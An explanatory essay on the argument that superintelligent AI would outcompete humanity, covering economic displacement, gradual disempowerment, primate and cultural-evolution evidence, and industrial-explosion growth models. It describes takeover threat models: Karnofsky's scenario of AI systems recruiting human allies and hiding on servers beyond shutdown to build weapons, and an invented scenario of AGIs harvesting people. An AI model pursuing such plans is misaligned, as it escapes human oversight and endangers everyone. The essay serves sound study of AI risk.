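# The argument that superintelligent AI would outcompete humanity and make humans irrelevant

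## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

The argument that superintelligent AI would outcompete humanity is one of several arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human control of the world, and perhaps human life. People run the planet because they build better tools, cooperate in far larger groups and pass on more knowledge than any other species. If AI surpassed people in all three, proponents argue, people would gradually end up in roughly the position other animals are in now. AI could cause this without being hostile, just by doing work better and more cheaply than people until nobody had a reason to give that work to a person.

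Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the work people do. Some writers use a less demanding definition. *The Compendium*, a long online document by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, counts AI as AGI once it can do every task a person can do on a computer, which excludes physical work such as bricklaying. An AI agent is a system that uses software or machines to carry out tasks over many steps without a person dictating each step. Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI, measured in operations per second or in total operations.

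Different authors lean on different parts of the argument. In full it runs like this:

1. Humans dominate other species because of their tools, their large-scale coordination and the knowledge they accumulate.
2. Advanced AI would have more of each.
3. AI would therefore do every task better than people do, and with fewer resources.
4. Those who run firms, armies and states would then replace people with AI, since rivals who did so would beat them.
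5. People whose work nobody needs lose their income, then their influence, and then perhaps their means of living.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, illustrates the opening comparison with a picture of an orangutan using a stick to get at some juice. Humans, meanwhile, use systems of tools, structures and coordinated behaviour to control the orangutan. Would orangutans have been wise to feel safe about inventing humans? The picture makes premises 1 and 2 vivid, but an analogy can only make the later steps more plausible. Someone who finds the comparison silly could still reach premise 3 by watching what AI systems do from year to year.

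Today's systems do not satisfy premise 3. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the everyday work of a research organisation. The best two met 65% of the standards that apply to its human staff, and did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

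### Three conclusions that need different premises

People who say that AI will make humans "irrelevant" may mean that nobody will need human work, that humans will lose control of events, or that humans will die out. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others.

Economic irrelevance is the state in which production would lose almost nothing if people stopped working. It requires premise 3 at full strength and enough AI to cover every job. It does not require premise 4, because people could be irrelevant in this sense while law or habit kept them in paid work. Wages disappear only when employers actually replace people.

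Disempowerment is people's lasting loss of influence over the course of events, whether or not they stay alive and comfortable. For this to happen, premise 4 has to hold for governments and armies as well as for firms, and people who lose their jobs have to lose their influence too. Losing a job does not automatically have that effect, since pensioners do no paid work and politicians still court them. In one respect, though, disempowerment is easier to reach than irrelevance, because AI does not have to be better at everything. AI that was bad at plumbing but made better decisions than any minister or chief executive could end up making most of the decisions that matter, even if every plumber kept their job.

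The conclusion that humans would go extinct depends on the last step of premise 5, which needs support from outside the five premises. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat extinction separately from both civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment. Human populations live in scattered places and very different circumstances, and some would adapt to almost any disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and evidence of severe disruption is not enough to show that.

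*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which humans keep AI systems aligned, that is, acting in line with human interests, through continual upkeep. As the AI population grows, each system gets a smaller share of that upkeep, until alignment disappears. The proof that human numbers then fall to zero also requires that AI be able to outgrow humans without any upkeep from them. If that condition holds, growth in AI numbers is enough to eliminate humans, without any attack or ill will. The model does not establish whether the condition holds in the real world.

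*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an invented scenario in which the argument's conclusions come true one at a time, in an unusual order. Two AGI systems built to run companies come to govern the survivors of a global war and keep them entertained. The survivors have no political influence, but the economy still needs some of them. The systems then quietly build a fleet of robots until the economy needs no people at all. Only after that do they start harvesting living matter, including humans, for building material and fuel. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely this outcome is, but it shows that people can stop being needed without being killed, and that their deaths require a further reason, which here is that the systems have a use for the carbon in their bodies.

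### Competition and takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competitive pressure could cause humanity to lose its influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. Suppose one freight company lets AI agents choose routes, suppliers and prices, while another requires a manager to approve each decision. The first answers customers in seconds and charges less, so customers leave the second, whose board must either drop the approvals or close the company. Competition has then displaced the human decision-makers, even though nobody seized anything and people made a sensible choice at every point.

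In a takeover, AI systems seize control against people's will. Holden Karnofsky sketches one in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. In his scenario, companies spread AI systems through the economy because doing so is profitable, and the systems mostly behave well. Meanwhile, the systems recruit human allies, who rent property and servers for them in places where no one can easily shut them down. From these bases, the AI systems make money, build weapons and wait until they can win.

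The first story, displacement, differs from the second, takeover, in who makes the choices. Displacement requires only that customers, managers and officials keep picking the better offer, whereas a takeover requires AI systems whose goals conflict with those of people and which act together on those goals. A takeover can also be slow. Karnofsky's AI systems spend a long stretch as ordinary commercial products, and AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* allows for AI with bad goals that gradually comes to control the future by accruing power and resources.

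So an objection can defeat one without affecting the other. If engineers proved that every AI system obeys its owner, Karnofsky's scenario would no longer hold, but the two freight companies would be in the same position as before.

The stories also reinforce each other, which is one reason writers treat them as one. Ordinary competition puts AI into payrolls, power grids and armies, and a takeover attempt that started from those systems would be much harder to resist than one that started from a laboratory.

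### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the takeover version its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that could improve its own design, break into software across the world, manipulate people, out-plan them, grow rich and invent weapons that overwhelm armies. A year later Bostrom asked why chimpanzees had never flicked the off switch on humanity. Bostrom answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do this better than humans do.

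Others took up the ape comparison, and AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* collects their versions. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Richard Ngo warned in 2020 that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2024, thought the reasoning very far from airtight but still used it as the best two-sentence explanation of the risk. That seems about right for the analogy on its own, since it explains the worry to a newcomer but most of the argument still has to be made.

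Karnofsky argued in a 2022 essay that the threat does not require superintelligence. Human-level AI would be enough, because the computers that trained the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it. This version of the argument depended on AI's numbers and resources rather than its cleverness, but it still involved an attack. In 2025, Kulveit and co-authors made a version that relied on ordinary incentives instead.

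The species comparison has since taken on an economic form too. Its proponents describe AGI as a new intelligent species that would in time be faster, smarter, better coordinated and more numerous than people. They object to classing AI as capital because, unlike a lathe or a lorry, AGI in their sense would found companies and learn new trades. It would also build the chips, power supplies and robots that make more AGI. Their precedent is humanity, which grew from a few thousand individuals to some eight billion by creating its own opportunities. AGI could grow far faster in the same way, since a new AGI worker would take only as long to produce as a chip, while a human worker takes two decades.

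In public debate, the claim that AI will replace humans is more common than the claim that competition will cause it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers in the AI risk debate say into chains of reasoning. Six speakers argued that AI would make humans obsolete and succeed them as the dominant species, but only one argued that competitive selection would bring this about.

### Four arguments in one

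AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list from 2024, covers the wider field, and it keeps apart several lines of thought that the outcompetition argument joins. Six of the ten lie outside it. They concern:

- competent AI agents whose goals clash with human welfare;
- people who, with AI behind them, would choose a future that most others find catastrophic;
- dangerous technologies that AI would help to invent and spread;
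- systems whose workings their own makers do not understand;
- the sheer size of AI's effects;
- expert opinion, since the median members of several expert groups frequently put something like 0.4% to 5% on extinction or a similar loss of power.

The other four are the parts of the outcompetition argument. The "second species" argument supplies premises 1 and 2. "Loss of control via inferiority" is the claim that AI will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will hand most decisions over to it and thereby lose control of the future. "Loss of control via speed" adds the claim that events may move too quickly for anyone to make a considered choice. "Multi-agent dynamics" is the claim that competition can produce results that no competitor wants, because whatever survives best spreads, and that AI will sharpen such competition. This is why the second freight company cannot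 simply decline to take part.

Keeping the four separate helps when weighing objections. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and do not seem to dominate them. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that intelligence as such brings dominance, but it has no bearing on whether a board will let software set its company's prices. Another objection it lists is that human dominance comes from culture and stored knowledge, and owes little to individual intelligence. The outcompetition argument already includes accumulated knowledge in premise 1, so this objection becomes a reason to ask how much knowledge AI systems could accumulate and share. A third objection is stronger. Powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones, yet they do not wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually gained independence. This counts against the claim that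 disempowerment would lead to extinction, but does not rule out disempowerment itself.

The joined argument also differs from its parts in how it reaches a bad outcome. In the inferiority argument, AI Impacts includes a separate premise that a future people do not control will probably go badly for them. Premise 5 of the outcompetition argument is meant to support that claim by describing how people without work would lose first their income and then their protection. This is more informative, and it gives critics more claims to dispute.

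### Who disagrees

Some economists expect trade, or the ownership of capital, to protect people even from AI that outclasses them. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that under surprisingly weak conditions even a greedy, misaligned superintelligence would stop short of taking everything, though each case Thompson considers leaves people worse off than the one before. Others expect institutions to change slowly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar group of sceptics, who doubt that AI will bring capabilities radical enough to overturn existing economic and geopolitical arrangements. A further group expects AI to remain under human direction. Their reasons, which AI Impacts includes among its counterarguments, are that people do not generally lose power by owning software far better than themselves, and that they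 can track which AI systems deserve trust and make those systems compete for users.

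## Why do humans dominate other species?

The "second species" argument bases a prediction about AI on a comparison between humans and other animals. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* sets it out in four steps. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better. If another "species" did both better than humans, it would dominate humans in the same way. AI will in effect be such a species. Therefore AI will dominate humans. The argument depends most on the first step, because if something else explains human dominance, a machine could outthink people without gaining control over them.

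AI Impacts uses "dominance" in a fairly narrow sense, tied to conflicts over land. When people and other animals want the same land, people usually get it. Humans have not beaten mosquitoes or bacteria in any general sense.

One of the two main explanations for human dominance is that individual humans, whose brains are about three times the size of a great ape's, reason better. The other is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and adds to. On this account, people owe most of their power to what others worked out. In 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described a mechanism for this in which people copy the most skilled person they can find, a few of the copies turn out better than the original, and the next learners copy those.

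The timing of humanity's rise supports the view that our dominance comes from culture. People with brains much like ours lived as foragers for about 200,000 years, and farming is only about 12,000 years old. Brains did not grow between the first farms and the first power stations, so the abilities humans gained in that time must have come from something else. But chimpanzees had just as much time and developed nothing comparable, so something about human minds must make culture possible.

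### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared the cognitive skills of humans and other apes in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and telling a working tool from a useless one. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a puzzle after watching a person solve it.

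Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored 74% and the apes between 33% and 36%. If humans just had more general intelligence, the children should have led on both kinds of task. The gap was widest in learning from a demonstration, where the children scored 86%, the chimpanzees 10% and the orangutans 7%. When the task was to fetch an out-of-reach reward with a stick, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children.

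In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected to the social scores. The testers were human, which matters much more when the task is to read another creature's behaviour than when it is to use a stick. The children also had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions, while the apes sat alone. In a reply printed with the letter, Herrmann's team said that the children had been shyer with the strangers than the apes were, and that the one study to compare human and ape demonstrators directly had found no difference. The reply seems adequate on the main point, though a single study is weak evidence. Both sides agree that apes learn from each other, but Herrmann's team found that apes more often ignore the method they have watched and solve the problem in their own way.

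The children's age is a bigger limitation for the argument about AI, because human brains keep growing after two and a half, and the experiment could not show how much raw reasoning ability the later growth adds. The children already did better than the apes at working out hidden causes when no tool was involved. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allowed that humans might specialise in understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Individual intelligence may still help explain human dominance, but the earliest and largest human advantage is in learning from others.

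### Whether larger groups keep more skills

If learning from others is what counts, population size should matter. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled this effect to explain why Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than mainland Aboriginal Australians. People walked to Tasmania from the mainland about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 inhabitants used a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn canoes.

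The archaeology suggests that the Tasmanians had lost some of these skills. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools seven thousand years ago, but only one for every fifteen four thousand years ago. After that, bone tools disappear from the record.

In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in a pool of *N* learners. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, with a spread β, so a few come out better. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

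$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

where ε is a constant of about 0.577. Copying errors pull average skill down. A larger pool pushes it up, because the best of a thousand attempts will usually beat the best of ten. Skill grows only if *N* is larger than $e^{\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon}$.

Suppose one craft is so hard to copy that α is eight times β, while an easier craft has a ratio of seven. The harder craft needs about 1,670 learners to survive, and the easier one about 620. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had around 800 potential learners for a given skill, after leaving out children, older people and the sex that did not practise it. The easier craft would therefore last on the island and the harder one would decay. These ratios are invented, and Henrich could only hope that experimental archaeologists would one day measure real ones. Still, the model fits the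 archaeological finding that Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while the more complicated bone tools disappeared.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up clothing and fishing because these were no longer worth the effort in their climate. Henrich responded by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and offered much the same food. The people there had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears and sewn-bark canoes. They also outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

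*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes the model's assumptions and its fit to the evidence. It argues that foragers mostly learn from their parents and seldom seek out the best craftsman on the island. In simulations where everyone copies a parent, or copies whatever is most common, the link between population and skill disappears. The paper also points out that people who start to lose a skill can practise more or accept a smaller catch instead of switching to a simpler tool.

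*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, is convincing on this point. It notes that the 2004 paper had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best performer only some of the time, change is slower but the threshold stays the same. The link disappears only if everyone learns solely from their parents, and studies of living foragers show that people also learn from others, especially skills such as hunting, where ability varies a lot.

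Field evidence gives less support to Henrich's population hypothesis. *Expanding the causal menu*, a 2024 paper on human behavioural evolution, reports surveys of hunter-gatherers in which the risk of food shortages predicted the complexity of toolkits better than population density did. It also quotes a review by Collard and co-workers, who found that more than two-thirds of the tests so far had failed to support the hypothesis. Henrich and colleagues object that such tests measure the size of each group, when what matters is how many people share information across groups. The objection is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because there is no record of how many people shared information in prehistory. The dispute is only about the effect of population size and does not affect the broader claim that people depend on inherited knowledge.

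Experiments avoid the problem of missing records. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes one in which Maxime Derex and co-workers recruited 366 male students in 2013 and put them in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one in a computer game that scored the design by how much food it would catch. Over 15 rounds, students could see their teammates' designs and scores and revise their own. Most began with tools worse than the one in the video, but those in groups of 8 and 16 ended with tools as good or better. The two sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of larger groups may level off quickly.

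*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) objected that this method treats teammates as if they did not influence each other. It estimated that a person playing alone would have an 80% chance of finishing on the arrowhead, the simpler tool. At that rate, both members of a pair would finish on arrowheads 64% of the time, while all sixteen members of a large group would do so about 3% of the time. Large groups preserved the harder skill largely because they had more people who might retain it. There was no clear sign that individuals in them became more capable, since the upward trend was not statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't show that bigger groups are smarter, but preserving skills in this way is enough for culture to accumulate.

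The economist Michael Kremer applied similar reasoning to all of human history in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something and that any number of people can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology, *A*, is then proportional to population, *P*, or $\dot{A}/A = gP$, where *g* is the research productivity of one person. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people, so the population growth rate should also have risen in proportion to population. Estimates going back a million years roughly fit this until the 1960s, when growth slowed because richer families were having fewer children.

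Kremer also compared lands that the rising seas had separated. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, the same order as their size. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the people had died out. This is suggestive, but there are only five cases, and larger landmasses also had more plants and animals worth domesticating. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* gives reasons to expect such a pattern, because large populations contain more inventors and are less likely to lose a technique by bad luck.

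### One clever machine, or many that share what they know

If individual intelligence explains human dominance, the development to watch for is a machine that reasons far better than any person. Such a machine could be dangerous even if it were the only one.

If humans dominate other species because of culture, a lone machine is less alarming. A brilliant person who grew up on an island without teachers would probably not invent the bow, let alone the steam engine. A large population of machines that passed on what they learned would be much more worrying, because it would have the advantage that humans have over chimpanzees. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) expects replication and cultural learning among many AGIs to matter on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence. Even a single system would start with some of what humans have learned, since developers train language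 models on an enormous amount of human writing.

Henrich's equation helps show how machines might differ from humans. Perfect copying has no error and no spread, so α and β are both zero. A population of perfect copiers, however small, would never lose a skill. But it would also never improve through lucky mistakes, so its members would have to make progress by deliberate experiment.

The cultural explanation also gives some reason for comfort, because people can study and use a design that an AI produces, whereas chimpanzees could never read a human book. As long as people can follow the work, AI discoveries also add to human knowledge, and humans and AIs partly share one culture. The history of apes and humans doesn't show how long that would last.

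### Elephants and beetles

Among other animals, being cleverer does not seem to bring control. Besides the elephants and beetles of its list, AI Impacts mentions the calculator, which beats everyone at sums and dominates nobody. Tests like Herrmann's point the same way. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of apes. Ravens do about as well, according to a later study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Yet nobody would rank these animals by their power over the others. (Another possibility is that the tests are too coarse to pick up the differences that matter.)

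Elephants are more intelligent than beetles but do not dominate them. This is strong evidence against the idea that dominance rises smoothly with intelligence, but weaker evidence against a threshold. In Henrich's model, a population just below the critical size loses its skills and one just above it keeps adding to them, so a small difference in ability can eventually produce a huge difference in power. Elephants and beetles would both be below such a threshold, so comparing them would not show what happens above it. However, only one species has ever crossed the threshold, so nobody can check whether there is a second one above the human level. If there isn't, AI might be more intelligent than people without dominating them.

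### Conquest and recovery

The other objection comes from human history, where most colonised countries eventually regained their independence. In India, for example, a British trading company came to rule much of the subcontinent in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but the country became independent in 1947. Japan escaped conquest. After American warships forced it to open to trade in the 1850s, its government imported Western industry and weapons, and by 1905 it had defeated Russia in a war.

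However, a count of independent countries doesn't show what happened to each people. Australia and the United States are independent, but settlers founded their governments, and the earlier inhabitants never regained control. Tasmania is among the worst cases. The British began to settle there in 1803, and the colonial government later exiled most of the surviving Aboriginal people to Flinders Island. Only 47 of them were left when it closed that settlement in 1847. Descendants of these and other Aboriginal Tasmanians are alive today, but they have recovered only a little of the land.

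The outcome depended partly on what the stronger side wanted. The British wanted taxes, trade and soldiers from India, so they needed Indians alive and working, but in Tasmania they wanted pasture for sheep. Disease complicates the comparison, especially in the Americas, where European infections killed far more people than European weapons did, so much of the population collapse there had little to do with superior ability.

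This makes the objection less reassuring about AI than it first appears. While an AI economy still needed human workers, people would have bargaining power somewhat like that of Indians under British rule. If the economy stopped needing them, they would have to rely on law, ownership or goodwill, which horses lacked when engines took over their work.

Recovery also depended on learning. Colonised peoples had the same kind of brains as their rulers, and within a generation or two their engineers, lawyers and officers could match those of the empire. The two explanations of human dominance lead to different forecasts for AI. People could close some of the gap by studying if AI's lead came mostly from accumulated knowledge, but not if it came from a better kind of mind or one that ran thousands of times faster. In that case, the history of empires would be a poor guide to whether humans could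 recover.

### Arguing from a single case

Humans differ from chimpanzees in brain size, language, teaching, group size and hand shape. All of these changed in the same lineage, so we cannot tell from the human case which of them alone would have been enough for humans to dominate other species. Evidence from toddlers, islands and computer games helps to separate the causes, but each is a small-scale proxy for something much larger.

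It is also unclear which analogy to use. Nick Bostrom tells a fable about sparrows that want to raise an owl as their servant, and hints that this will end badly for them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* accepts that AI might turn out like the owl, but points out that many other analogies exist, such as mutualism, in which two species each provide something the other values. Dogs have benefited from living with a more powerful species, although people decide which dogs breed. Any reason to expect AI to be more like the owl than the dog has to come from facts about AI.

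Nobody built humans to be useful to gorillas, but companies build AI to be useful to people and discard versions that are not. AI Impacts quotes a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, reasons that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. An AI might not want to be dominant. Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* argues, without relying on the analogy, that AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own and that these will by default conflict with what people want. The outcompetition argument does not require AIs to have such goals, but it does need evidence that employers and governments would hand work over to them, which the comparison with gorillas cannot provide.

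Human dominance proves that one species can take over most of the world's useful land without planning to, and that other species may have no way to stop it. But one case is not enough to estimate how often a more capable newcomer becomes dominant.

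## What would AI gain from using and inventing tools?

A farmer can harvest a whole crop with a combine because other people invented the combine and built it with machines that others had made. AI could likewise do more by using existing tools, inventing new ones and building machines that make more machines. As of late 2026, AI is good at using software and has begun to invent, but it still depends on people for nearly all physical production.

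### Using the tools people have made

To use an existing tool, an AI system needs a way to operate it and enough skill to get a useful result. This is easiest with software. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Software also lets a system without a body affect the physical world to some extent. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares such systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet whose only link to Earth is the internet. They could still operate machines remotely.

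Robots are harder, mainly because of the control they need rather than their hardware. Technicians have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots, so a mechanical arm can evidently do skilled work if someone competent controls it. Binder infers that an AI able to do every remote job could supply that control, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. That is plausible, but *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) gives a reason to expect a delay. Developers can train AI on an enormous supply of documents, but data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

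Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models can run robot arms and fly drones. Robots are also getting cheaper. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. But repairs such as plumbing are much harder for robots than folding laundry.

Laboratory work is also difficult because someone has to interpret the results. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, mixed, heated and analysed powders for 17 days, and its operators announced 41 new materials. Outside chemists rechecked the data and concluded that none of them was new. The robots had handled the powders well enough, but the software had misread many of the measurements. The field moves quickly, so an episode from three years ago is a poor guide to what AI can do now. But it does show that an automated laboratory's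 usefulness depends on how well it interprets what it has made.

### Inventing new ones

An inventor has to judge which ideas deserve effort and then find out whether they work, without the instructions and record of past use that an existing tool comes with.

A good recent test of this involved HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving that a message or website is genuine). HAWK's designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US government standard. Experts had been reviewing it for two years when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that roughly halves its key strength, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are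 still impractical to break, and nobody had put HAWK into use. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), which gives the designers' side, confirms the weakness.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing at list prices. The one researcher supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on matters such as how to keep track of ideas. The price isn't obviously lower than that of a year of a human specialist's time, but the human specialists had missed the attack. An average success may cost more, since this was one of the strongest attacks Anthropic has found.

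In a second project, the same model worked on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Its first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then typed a few sentences telling it to look for something worth publishing, and within about a week it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. People chose the target, prompted the model to keep looking and checked the answer. The first two took minutes, so they seem unlikely to keep people in the process for long. Checking is harder, though the HAWK attack needed much less of it because anyone can run the attack and see whether it recovers the key.

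Cryptography and mathematics suit AI partly for that reason. AI systems have also settled open problems in mathematics, and large teams of agents have since produced results there and in biology. Someone who invents a battery or a drug has to make and test it, which takes laboratories, materials and time.

### Machines that build machines

An AI that invents a better robot still needs people to mine the copper, generate the electricity and build the factory. To do without them altogether, it would need a set of machines that could together make all their own parts.

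Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for what could happen once such a set existed. Robot factories would build more robot factories, making growth self-reinforcing. They describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, watching them through sensors such as phone cameras and advising each of them in real time. Next, robots and other machines take over all physical work. Finally, machines on the scale of atoms do the building. This last stage is by far the most speculative.

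Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, by combining a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office staff who move to manual jobs. The figure looks too high, because a bricklayer who works twice as fast also needs twice as many bricks, and the brickworks needs more clay and fuel to make them. But the order of events is relevant to whether AI would make humans irrelevant, because at this stage the economy would still need a great deal of manual work from people, even though it would have little use for their mental work.

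The pace of the second stage depends on how quickly machines can reproduce themselves. American manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of plant and equipment. If they put all of that value into new plant and equipment, they would need about two years to build as much as they started with. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten this to about one year, but the estimate is rough, and an appendix to their paper concludes with "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

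The difference between one year and six is larger than it sounds. A stock that starts at $N_0$ and doubles every $T$ years reaches

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

after $t$ years. Suppose there are a million robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations needed to make more. If the whole stock doubles every six years, there are about 3.2 million robots after a decade. With a doubling time of two years there are 32 million, and with one year there are just over a billion.

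This assumes that robots never get easier to make. In most industries, costs fall as firms gain experience, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the growth rate of the robot stock would double after somewhere between one and five doublings of the stock. If it takes three, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The million robots then become 512 million in five years and three months, instead of nine years. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite by the end of year six, so some physical limit has to stop the process first. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times might bottom out at days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They also propose an energy limit of about 100 trillion robots, which assumes that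 robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth and that each would need as much power as a human body.

Binder reaches a similar starting pace with much better data. The US government publishes tables of what each industry buys from every other, and these make it possible to calculate how fast the whole system could grow if it put all its output into copying itself. The calculation assumes that AI can do all human work but that no other technology improves. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's longer account, adds the obstacles one at a time. With factories running around the clock apart from normal maintenance, the results are:

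| Included in the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only, with free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Also costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Also delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 months |

The largest drop comes from people consuming part of the output, but the economy would still double in a little over two years. Robots make up so little of the total that their price hardly matters. Binder expects a mass-produced robot to cost about $30,000. If it worked day and night, replacing labour worth $30 an hour, it would earn that back in six weeks.

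The rates in the table are for an economy that has already reorganised around heavy industry. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* named advanced chip-making as the most likely bottleneck, but did not think it would prevent fairly fast growth.

A bigger reservation concerns the starting assumption that machines can do everything. Binder says that current systems are not close to AGI and that he tried and failed to automate his own job. The forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. That objection seems right. The tables are good evidence that raw materials and building times would not keep growth at its present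 rate once machines could do everything, but they don't show when or whether machines will be able to.

### People hold the same tools

One objection to the argument so far is that people would have AI's tools too. They own the computers, laboratories and robots, and they can use whatever AI invents. On this view, AI makes humanity stronger, as the steam engine did, and is not a second species competing with humans.

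Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* uses this to criticize the idea of runaway growth. New tools have always come from the existing stock of tools, with human ingenuity as one component among many. Vinding borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips on computers, and better chips make those computers faster, which helps Intel design the next chips. This loop has run for decades, yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Even a million times more agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy. Vinding adds that many engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double at most a couple of times.

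Vinding is right that most of what people can do depends on their technology and that thinking alone does not produce steel. But Intel's loop always included engineers, whom Intel could not manufacture. The economy as a whole can't manufacture workers either. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. The industrial-explosion argument is about what would happen without that limit, so steady growth in an economy that has always had it is weak evidence against the argument. The argument also doesn't require more efficient engines, because doubling the number of engines would be enough. Energy is a constraint, but Binder calculates that switching to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, which is still very fast.

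Automation would not have to be complete to change Vinding's picture a great deal. If people still had to do one task in twenty, those who had been doing the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow about twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that they could all learn the remaining task, which is optimistic if it is as hard to learn as brain surgery.

The objection also has a political version, in which many companies and governments own AI and so keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes that this would not help if the AI systems had goals of their own and coordinated against people. His reply only concerns takeover. In ordinary competition, every owner has equally good tools, and the question for each is whether a person using the tools gets better results than the tools do alone.

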